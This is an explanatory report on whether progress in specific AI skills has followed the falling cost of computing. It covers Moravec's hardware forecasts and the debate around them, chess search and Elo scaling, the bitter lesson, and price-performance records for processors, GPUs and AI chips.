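# Does progress in specific AI skills follow the falling cost of computing? The evidence, and how to measure skill over decades

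## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The cost of a computing operation has been falling for more than a century. Over the last seventy years, computers have also become better at playing chess, reading print, transcribing speech and many other tasks. Artificial intelligence researchers have long asked how closely these skills have followed improvements in hardware. A well-known answer comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI systems generally get better "at the same pace that AI researchers get access to faster hardware".

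Forecasters care about this question because hardware prices are easier to predict than skill. Records of computer prices go back decades and show fairly smooth change, while nobody has a reliable theory of when a program will manage some new task. If skill follows price, forecasters can use hardware prices to predict skill. Moravec did this by estimating the computing power of a human brain and extending the price curve, and he concluded that machines of that power would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on prices continuing to follow the curve. Writing for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2015) noted that by 2009 Moravec was allowing another 20 to 30 years to close the gap, seemingly because cost reductions had slowed.

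A newer version of the reasoning starts from the amount of computation that AI companies use. METR, a group that tests AI systems, rates them by "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes on half of its attempts. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that time horizon grows in proportion to the growth of computation. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, they projected that systems would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued.

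This report is about narrow skill, meaning performance on one defined kind of task, such as chess or speech transcription. Moravec's larger topic was general human-level intelligence, which is harder to define and much harder to measure.

### Three claims that sound like one

Moravec's sentence is about the hardware that researchers have, which is easy to confuse with the market price of hardware. The sentence can be read as at least three different claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

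The mildest claim, which we can call the compute claim, is that skill rises with the amount of computation a program uses, provided the method and the data stay the same. A chess program that played no better with ten times as long to compute each move would count against it, as would a family of language models whose members did no better with more training. Whitfill and colleagues tested two such families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a method and differ mainly in the amount of computation used to train them. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training computation in a nearly straight line across about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), flattening somewhat at the top. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests, and they do not regard two families as decisive.

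The stronger claim, the pace claim, is that skill rises at the same rate as computing gets cheaper. Any two quantities that rise smoothly for thirty years will correlate, whatever the cause, so the useful periods for testing this claim are those when the fall in prices sped up or stalled. If skill kept rising at its old rate while prices stalled, or stopped rising while prices kept falling, the pace claim is wrong for that period.

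The stopping claim is that skill would stop rising if computing prices stopped falling. It is the hardest claim to test because prices have never stopped falling for long. Continued gains during a long freeze in prices would refute it, whether they came from bigger budgets or from better programs. The pace claim could describe the past fairly well even if the stopping claim is false. Cheap hardware may have made the search for better methods less urgent, and a freeze in prices might lead researchers to resume it.

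### What a dollar buys, and how many dollars

Compute is the number of elementary operations, mostly additions and multiplications, that a program carries out. Learned systems use it at two stages. Training is the computation that produces the system, by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Inference is the computation that runs the finished system each time it picks a move or writes a sentence. Moravec expected the two stages to run on different machines, with big computers at the factory doing the learning and robots with modest processors running copies of the results. A hand-written chess program has no training stage, so all its compute is inference.

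More compute at either stage can raise performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, describes a model called s1 that scored substantially better on mathematics and science questions when it used more compute for each answer.

Price-performance is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys, after adjusting for inflation. Moravec's unit was MIPS (million instructions per second) per $1,000. Price-performance is different from Moore's law, though people often treat them as the same thing. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Packing in more transistors has usually made operations cheaper, but price-performance also depends on the seller's margin. The research group Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's relatively high margins leave its customers with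 less performance per dollar than some rival designs offer.

These quantities fit together in an identity:

compute used = spending × price-performance

Strictly, the right-hand side gives operations per second, so it must be multiplied by a fixed running time to match the left. The usual solution is to charge each job for the share of the hardware's working life it uses, and this charge is called an amortized cost. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the amortized cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

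The amount of compute bought is spending multiplied by computing performance per dollar, so it can grow while prices stand still if spending rises. From the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, the performance that a dollar of AI chips bought rose only about 6% a year. Quarterly spending on those chips rose from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion over the same period, according to the sales that Epoch AI lists, added together. The computing power sold per quarter therefore rose between seven- and eightfold, almost entirely because of larger budgets, and a forecast based on chip prices alone would have missed this growth.

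By the same identity, falling budgets can cancel gains in price-performance. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book on robots, described AI researchers working on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each delivered roughly 1 MIPS. Price-performance had risen about a thousandfold, but budgets per machine had fallen by about the same factor, so the compute available to a typical AI program had not grown. According to Moravec, the field stalled for those thirty years, with exceptions such as chess, where computer companies lent their best machines. If he is right, the episode supports the compute claim and contradicts the pace claim. But he gives no measured record of the skills that stalled, so the evidence is one participant's judgment.

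In the 2020s, training compute has grown more from higher spending than from better chip performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard dated November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold, although the periods do not quite match. Compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better performance per dollar accounts for about 0.17 of that, or roughly a quarter.

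A physical breakdown gives a similar result. In an analysis of models mostly from 2018 on, Epoch AI split the growth of training compute into faster chips (1.4-fold a year), more chips (1.7-fold) and longer training runs (1.5-fold). Only the faster chips are hardware progress, while the other two factors come from decisions to buy more chips and run them for longer.

Budgets cannot grow like this indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Three more years of tripling would take OpenAI past $1 trillion a year. Once spending levels off, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance does, and the falling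 price of computing will matter again in the way Moravec supposed.

### Better methods and more data

Compute is one of three inputs to machine learning. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes machine learning as computing power that executes algorithms that learn from data. Algorithmic progress means that a better method reaches the same performance with less compute. Data change means improvement from more, better or different training examples.

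The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year and that training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year. Researchers often combine gains in hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Data growth is harder to include because training on more examples takes more compute, so counting it separately would count some of the growth twice.

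An example from the same report shows why the compute claim must assume a fixed method. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. This is consistent with the claim that more compute helps a given method, but it means we can't infer a system's skill from its compute alone.

How much comfort this gives to anyone who rejects the stopping claim depends on where better methods come from. If researchers find them mainly by running large experiments, cheap hardware is behind the algorithmic progress as well. Whitfill and colleagues build this into their model. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and the efficiency of methods improves at a rate set by the compute available for experiments, with ideas possibly getting harder to find as methods improve. From there, and from the steady growth of both compute and time horizon between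 2019 and 2025, they derive

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

so that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of skill. The formula describes the long run. If experimental compute froze altogether, their equation for methods would still produce improvements, at a percentage rate that dwindled toward zero. They also assume that researchers' labor is not the bottleneck. In an appendix they add human labor as an input, and then a growing workforce can keep methods improving without more compute.

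*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes instead that the pace of progress depends on the amount of research compute, with diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. More capable systems also speed up research, so the same compute yields ten times the pace at the top of the capability scale as at the bottom. If compute is frozen in this model, progress continues and even accelerates. The two models disagree almost completely about the stopping claim because their builders made different assumptions about research. In either model, a freeze in prices would be milder than a freeze in compute, since budgets could still grow for a while.

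### Scales for skill

Pace also depends on the scale used to measure it. On a linear scale, equal steps add the same amount, so going from 10 to 20 is as large a step as going from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps multiply by the same factor, so going from 10 to 20 is as large a step as going from 50 to 100. Compute spans so many orders of magnitude that researchers nearly always plot it logarithmically. Fivefold growth a year, 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and a doubling every 5.2 months are three ways to write the same rate.

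For chess and Go the standard scale is the Elo rating, a score that players earn from game results. The difference between two ratings gives the expected result of a game:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Suppose A has a rating of 2,000 and B has 1,800. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316. A's expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. If draws are impossible, A has a 76% chance of winning; otherwise a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so Elo is already a logarithmic scale. If a program gains the same number of points every year, its odds against a fixed earlier version of itself grow by the same factor every year.

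Many other tests report percentage accuracy, which behaves quite differently near the top. Take an invented transcription program:

| Year | Words right | Words wrong | Gain in accuracy since the previous row | Fall in error, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 80% | – | – |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 40 points | 0.3 |
| 10 | 96% | 4% | 36 points | 1.0 |
| 15 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 3.6 points | 1.0 |

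Accuracy improved most in the first five years and hardly at all in the last five. The logarithm of the error improved least in the first five years, and as much in the last five as in the five before. Both descriptions are correct. If compute had grown tenfold in each period, a critic could cite the accuracy figures to argue that hardware had stopped helping, while an enthusiast could cite the error figures to argue that each tenfold increase in compute now cut mistakes tenfold.

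Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, points out that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. Doubling a chess program's speed doubles the positions it can examine in a given time but raises its Elo rating by a roughly fixed number of points. So a rate of skill improvement can't be called the same as a rate of price decline until someone sets a conversion rate between them, such as a number of Elo points per doubling of price-performance. The pace claim can then be tested, and it fails if the conversion rate changes from one decade to the next.

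Progress in usefulness can also differ from progress in a score. Grace gives the example of machine translation, where progress in percentage accuracy appeared to have slowed. But a percentage point gained at around 90% accuracy is arguably more useful to someone who relies on the software than one gained at around 30%.

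## Arguments that skill should follow hardware, and arguments against

From thirty years of experiments in robot vision, Moravec roughly estimated that a computer working in real time needs about 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a patch of gray, 100 MIPS to follow a road, 1,000 MIPS for a coarse sense of three-dimensional space and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. Programs had already found objects in clutter on 10-MIPS machines, but they took about an hour.

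### From the retina to the brain

To get from robot vision to a human brain, Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand it well, and robot vision programs do a similar job. The optic nerve has about a million fibers, and each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so

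1,000,000 fibers × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimeter as the retina, matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. That allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, probably too few to simulate it. Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

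He estimated the brain's memory by allowing one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. This gives 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio that ordinary computers had kept throughout their history. The match is weak support because he assumed the figure of one byte per synapse.

Moravec also checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. A general-purpose computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have to run at roughly 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue, or 1/30 of the figure for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But he had no separate evidence for that number, and if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, an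 efficiency of 1/3 might have seemed just as plausible.

### The freeze and the chess exception

Moravec used the retina calculation to estimate the brain's computing power. His evidence that a lack of power was holding AI back was that the computing power available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. He blamed this mainly on funding, which fell while the number of research groups grew, but also on habit and a belief that the early machines should have been enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of the field and his adviser, thought existing computers could support human-level AI and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

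By 1990 a low-end personal computer cost $1,000 and ran at 1 MIPS, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper. From then on, the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to show skills that had seemed out of reach. Good programs for reading print appeared when common computers reached 10 MIPS, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces followed at 100 MIPS. In 1992 Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II transcribed continuous speech from arbitrary English speakers, using a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

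Chess serves as the comparison group because its programs ran on borrowed supercomputers and so avoided the freeze. Their ratings rose from about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec (1998) charted these ratings in *Agony to ecstasy* and attributed the rise to "a handful of good ideas" and especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences that the machines could explore. Oil exploration and intelligence work also kept their access to large computers, but their results were mostly secret.

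Factors other than hardware complicate the comparison. Chess has exact rules and a clear measure of success, and Moravec noted that its prestige attracted talented programmers as well as fast machines. AI's revival in the 1990s also brought new methods and new data. Sphinx II learned from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers, so faster hardware alone can't explain its success.

### The forecast in 2026

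Moravec revised his forecast several times. In the 1970s he estimated that matching a brain would take a trillion operations a second, and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could connect enough chips to do it in about ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10 trillion, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the estimate to 100 trillion but, because prices had been falling faster, expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

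The processing speed Moravec predicted became available roughly when he expected. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500 in 2025, at about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Prices in general have about doubled since 1997, so after inflation the card costs only a little more than Moravec's $1,000. It reaches that speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, which makes it less flexible than the computers he had in mind. It also has only 32 gigabytes of memory, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for a brain.

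In 2025 Epoch AI found that such a card could run language models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier, though the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Training a model takes far more computation. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 operations to train, according to Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). At 10^14 operations a second, that would take about 32 years. One of Moravec's factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, could have done it in 12 days. But training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, so a leading model of 2026 would take the same computer about five centuries. Very capable systems can now run on cheap machines, but only because a few companies spent enormous sums developing those systems.

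Even a perfect hardware forecast would not have predicted when AI would gain specific skills. Yudkowsky (2021) argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the arrival of human-level AI depends on the computing power available, the state of knowledge about algorithms, and how much computing power human-level AI would need at each state of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they know much less about the second and almost nothing about the third.

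A later forecast partly supports him. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra combined several brain-based and evolutionary estimates of the compute that human-level AI would need, and her forecast centered on the 2050s. Alexander found that she had been close on spending and the price of compute. But she had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, and the real figure was about 200%. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating the compute needed, and that she got this seriously wrong too. Narrow skills are a better test in this respect, because once a program has reached a given level, researchers can look up how much compute it used.

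### Whose computer sets the pace?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the most powerful one that any AI researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, the field could speed up by firing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If it depends on the most powerful one, the 1-MIPS workstations are irrelevant, and Moravec needed to show what the best machines could do between 1960 and 1990.

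Moravec answered that AI had never had the money for a serious supercomputer, and that the unusual parallel machines that a few laboratories did get were of little use. In 1992 he tried to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, only twice the 20 MIPS of his desktop workstation. As for firing researchers, he calculated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would multiply the power available to each remaining researcher by 100, a lead of about seven years with power doubling yearly. But he thought the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%.

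Hanson pointed out that by this logic progress would still speed up after the cut. Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but wrote that under current conditions computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

Moravec followed this with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers each cost $100,000 a year and use a workstation that costs another $100,000. If the cost of computing halves every year, their workstations reach the power of a brain in year 20. If the same budget is spent on ten researchers with supercomputers, they have that power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time.

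Hanson replied that the model lacked its most important part, a formula for how the rate of successful trials depends on both the number of researchers and the power of their machines. He added that if each researcher stayed equally productive no matter how many worked at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people that day. The plan sounds absurd because most people believe that research takes time and that work on slow machines teaches something. Whitfill and colleagues in effect proposed the kind of formula Hanson wanted in their model of time horizons.

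Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought computing power was the limit there. They chose problems where they thought the limit was knowledge, meaning how many facts a program had. A sample made up of fields limited by computing power will show skill following hardware even if most of AI does not. Moravec replied that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs vast computing power as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether that knowledge would also arrive at the pace of hardware. Moravec answered that bigger systems would indeed need much more experimentation and data gathering, and he hoped that a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

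In the same commentary, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. When he scaled by number of neurons instead of volume, he found that Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power might be 10 to 100 times too low. A different estimate, based on the connections within the cortex, gave 10 billion MIPS. A hundredfold error would push the forecast back only about seven years if computing power doubled every year, but much longer at the slower rates of recent years.

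Wlodzislaw Duch argued that speed is only one of the things AI needs. His example was the fifth-generation project, an earlier AI program whose planners had emphasized how many logical inferences per second its machines would make. Not much came of it, he wrote. Moravec's history includes no such case of hardware advancing without the skill. Moravec replied that scale still mattered more than most of the field believed, and that the mobile robots around him had gone from failing to cross a room in the 1980s to driving cross-country.

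David Villa asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a computer powerful enough for AI. Moravec saw no demand for one and preferred to wait, because computing power was growing exponentially over time, while spending more money brought "merely linear increases". He did not foresee that spending would also grow exponentially, as it has in the 2020s.

### Looking ahead in a game

One argument about chess comes from the structure of the game. A program chooses a move by working through its possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, then scoring the positions reached. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) estimates how long this would take. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side leads to about 1,000 positions, and three moves by each side to about a billion. At a microsecond per position, the computer would need more than 16 minutes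 to choose a move. Looking one move further for each side would take a thousand times as long, or more than 11 days.

In general,

positions = (moves per turn)^(half-moves ahead)

where a half-move is one move by one side. Turned around, this becomes

half-moves ahead = log(positions) / log(moves per turn)

so depth grows with the logarithm of compute. With 30 moves per turn, ten times the compute buys about 0.7 of a half-move, wherever the program starts from. If each extra half-move adds the same number of Elo points, then exponential growth in compute gives steady, linear growth in rating. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found roughly this pattern in the history of chess programs, with about 240 points for each tenfold increase.

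If a program gains 240 points from each tenfold increase in computing, its skill could follow prices. When a dollar buys a fixed multiple of the previous year's computing every year, a program on a constant budget gains a fixed number of points a year. If prices stop falling, each further 240 points costs ten times as much as the last. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as hardware improves more slowly.

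However, the formula gives only search depth. In chess, each extra half-move has been observed to add the same number of Elo points, but this pattern could fail at great depths, where a program has fewer mistakes left to correct. The branching of the tree is also not enough to predict the gain. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so the same increase in compute should add about half as much lookahead in Go. Yet Thompson and colleagues found almost the same Elo gain in both games.

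Better methods also change how much skill a given amount of computing produces. Shannon proposed that programs should follow only promising lines, as people do. In one experiment he cited, a chess master chose a move after considering 44 positions. At a normal tournament pace of three minutes a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions, enough for a full search of about seven half-moves. According to Moravec, it looked ahead an average of fourteen half-moves. A full search to that depth would have required a machine about ten billion times as fast.

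Chess programs such as Deep Blue skip lines that cannot affect their choice. This has the same effect as reducing the number of moves per turn from 30 to about six, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.3 half-moves of search depth instead of 0.7. A better method therefore makes later hardware more useful, and a gain can't be divided neatly between method and hardware.

### The bitter lesson

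The best-known argument that also covers skills with no tree of moves to search, such as transcribing speech or recognizing a face, comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation have won "by a large margin", ultimately because the cost of computation kept falling. In his account, researchers tend to treat their compute as fixed, which makes building in human knowledge the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first, but within a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available, and a method that can use it overtakes the one with built-in knowledge.

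Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. In vision, researchers first wrote programs that detected edges or simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learn which features to detect. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more compute.

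Sutton argues that cheap hardware determines which methods succeed, which still allows for substantial algorithmic progress. The successful methods in his examples were new as well as compute-heavy, and he credits the success in Go partly to learning through self-play. But his four examples are all successes, and the essay leaves out compute-heavy projects that failed, such as the fifth-generation machines that Duch mentioned.

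The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* within about a week. His essay, *A Better Lesson*, argued that human ingenuity was still needed and had only moved to other parts of the work. Networks that label images succeed partly because people designed them to recognize an object anywhere in the picture. A network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure and label its training examples, which Brooks counted as another way of building in human knowledge.

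Brooks also objected on practical grounds that progress in chips was slowing, that training already cost more than university departments could afford, and that self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computing, compared with 20 for a human brain. He was right that universities would fall behind. But he called the trend unsustainable, and in the seven years since, companies have kept it going by spending more. His point about ingenuity is harder to dismiss, because Sutton also allows some built-in structure. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, which is the design Brooks had in mind. They disagree about how much such structure will matter as compute grows.

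### Why do hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates?

In 2013 Hanson asked why algorithms seemed to have improved about as fast as computer hardware. Hardware had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, far faster than almost any other useful thing had improved. According to several studies, including Grace's survey of six domains, the rate for algorithms was within a factor of two of that. Huge companies make hardware through closely coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that watch and copy one another. It would be odd for two such different processes to run at the same unusual speed by chance.

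Hanson's preferred explanation was that better hardware also drives progress in algorithms. Researchers have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but testing them takes computing power, so cheaper computing lets them try more ideas and find more good ones. He later added a second route, in which people already know the better algorithm but their machines are too small for it to help. Suppose one method takes n² steps to solve a problem of size n, and another takes 1,000 × n. The first is faster for any problem smaller than 1,000, and the second for anything larger. On a computer that can handle only problems smaller than 1,000, switching to the second method would make the work slower.

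The rival explanation is that a third factor drives both hardware and algorithms, such as economic growth, the speed at which researchers share results, or the rate at which people can learn. However, these causes also affect many other technologies that have not improved a millionfold. A cause specific to digital technology would avoid this objection, but Hanson noted that many digital technologies improve much more slowly.

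The efficiency of AI algorithms now grows faster than the computing that a dollar buys, and its growth is closer to that of total training compute. This fits Hanson's explanation if the number of ideas researchers can test depends on their total compute, including the extra from bigger budgets. It also fits the common-cause explanation, since the AI boom has brought in both more researchers and more chips.

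### What the arguments predict

Researchers can test whether compute was the limit by running old programs on new machines. They can also run new programs on old machines to see whether better methods depend on fast hardware. The most useful fields for distinguishing Hanson's explanation from the common-cause explanation are those where hardware progress slowed while research continued as before.

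| Argument | What we should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power sets the pace | Skills stall when researchers' compute stalls, and recover when it grows | Steady gains during the freeze on 1-MIPS machines |
| Knowledge is the limit in many fields | Old programs gain little from faster machines, and skill rises with data or encoded facts | Large gains from compute alone, with program and data unchanged |
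| Lookahead in games | Each tenfold increase in compute adds a similar number of Elo points, and better programs gain more from it | Gains that shrink quickly with each further increase |
| The bitter lesson | Programs with built-in knowledge lead on small machines and lose their lead as compute grows | Built-in knowledge that keeps its advantage at every scale |
| Cheap hardware produces better algorithms | Algorithmic progress slows after researchers' compute stops growing | Algorithmic progress that continues at its old rate for many years |
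| A common cause drives both | Algorithmic progress continues when only hardware slows | Algorithmic progress that slows along with hardware while research effort stays the same |

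## Price records for computing and memory

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four attempts to track computing power per dollar over several decades. The number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown about tenfold every five years since the 1940s, and closer to tenfold every four years over the quarter-century to 2015. Two of the four series, including the best known, by the economist William Nordhaus, rest largely on figures that Moravec collected, so they are not an independent check on his price curve. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate set of prices gathered by the computer scientist John McCallum and found a similar rate, tenfold every 5.6 years.

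Sandberg and Bostrom found a slower rate, tenfold every 7.7 years, when they counted floating-point operations, the arithmetic on fractional numbers that most AI programs rely on. Over 70 years, the difference between the two rates compounds to a factor of more than a thousand. Anyone who claims that a skill has kept pace with the price of computing therefore needs to specify which operations are being priced.

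The pace has also varied between decades. Nordhaus found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year from 1980 to 2001. Sandberg and Bostrom placed the slow period in the 1970s and 1980s. Both slow periods overlap with the decades when Moravec says AI stalled. That timing fits the claim that AI progress keeps pace with the falling cost of computing, but Moravec blamed shrinking budgets, and price records can't show whether budgets or slower price declines held the field back.

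### The slowdown

By 2017 the trend had weakened. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) found that the cost of computing on the cheapest hardware was falling tenfold only every 10 to 16 years. That hardware was graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The estimate used manufacturers' stated peak speeds, while a separate estimate from benchmark scores was tenfold every 12 years. The researchers saw no sign of slowing between 2011 and 2017, so any slowdown had come earlier. They also noted that the older series used different measures, which might explain some of the gap. They had found many of their mistakes by checking results that seemed unbelievable, and they warned that the remaining mistakes therefore probably made the results look more believable than they should.

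Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, built a more careful series for 2000 to 2022. They joined successive versions of a standard benchmark using machines that had run more than one version, then matched the scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices. For ordinary processors, averaged over four benchmarks, a tenfold fall in the cost of computing would take about 5 years at the 2000 to 2005 rate, 11 years at the 2005 to 2015 rate, and about 70 years at the 2015 to 2022 rate. The last figure is so high partly because the cost of computing rose on one of the four benchmarks. On the two benchmarks that measure how many tasks a machine finishes in a given time, a tenfold fall would take 20 to 24 years at the 2015 to 2022 rate.

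Heat explains part of the slowdown. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so manufacturers could fit more onto a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When power use stopped falling in proportion to size, manufacturers added more processing cores instead, which helps only if a task can be split into parts that run at the same time. Neural network calculations split very well, and GPUs are suited to such work. GPUs kept improving faster than ordinary processors, but they slowed too. The cost of computing on them fell at a rate of tenfold every 7 years until 2015 and tenfold every 12 years after that.

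| Hardware | Period | Years per tenfold improvement at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, instructions per second | 1940s to 2014 | about 5 |
| Ordinary processors | 2000–2005 | 5 |
| Ordinary processors | 2005–2015 | 11 |
| Ordinary processors | 2015–2022 | about 70 |
| GPUs | 2006–2015 | 7 |
| GPUs | 2015–2022 | 12 |
| AI chips | 2023–2025 | 6 |

Whether AI skill has kept pace with the falling cost of computing depends heavily on which hardware is used for the comparison. By 2015, AI researchers had largely moved to GPUs, and GPU prices were still falling. Using the price of ordinary processors after that date would miss this decline and make skill appear to have improved much faster than computing did.

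### AI chips since 2023

The figure for AI chips in the last row is the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured. The formula is

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold in a quarter / total price of all chips sold in that quarter

The average weights each chip's performance per dollar by its share of the quarter's spending. In the second quarter of 2024, 70% of spending went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200. By the end of 2025, 79% went to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, whose two main versions offered 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100. The average rose about 2.4-fold between those two quarters, while the H100's performance per dollar rose only about 12%.

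This explains why progress came in a jump after the nearly flat period up to mid-2024. The jump also reflects a limit of the data, because Epoch AI used a single price for almost every chip, so it missed later discounts. A trend line fitted through the jump rises 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, giving 37 times the performance per dollar, or growth of 49% a year over nine years.

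Performance here means the peak speed on the specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. If a chip does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, a company that switches its training from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers gets twice as many operations, but performance by this formula stays the same. Real programs also run below peak speed, often because data arrives too slowly from memory. Epoch AI valued Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer.

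The series stops at the end of 2025 and covers only purchase prices. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rental rates for four Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% from October 2026. Rents can rise while newer chips improve, but a trend fitted to 2023–2025 may not describe the prices AI developers faced in 2026.

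### How much growth came from cheaper chips?

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about a quarter of that growth has come from cheaper chips and most of the rest from higher spending.

Comparing GPT-3 with Grok 4 gives nearly the same split. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations and about $2 million, while training xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 took 5 × 10^26 operations and about $500 million. Compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost rose 250-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for 75% of the increase in compute.

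The share of growth in training compute that comes from cheaper chips is uncertain. Epoch AI puts that growth between fourfold and sixfold a year. Combining this range with the range for chips gives a share anywhere from 17% to 37%. The share also varies by period. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of spending. At that rate, Coyle and Hampton's GPU prices would imply that cheaper chips account for about 22% of the growth before 2015 and 13% afterward.

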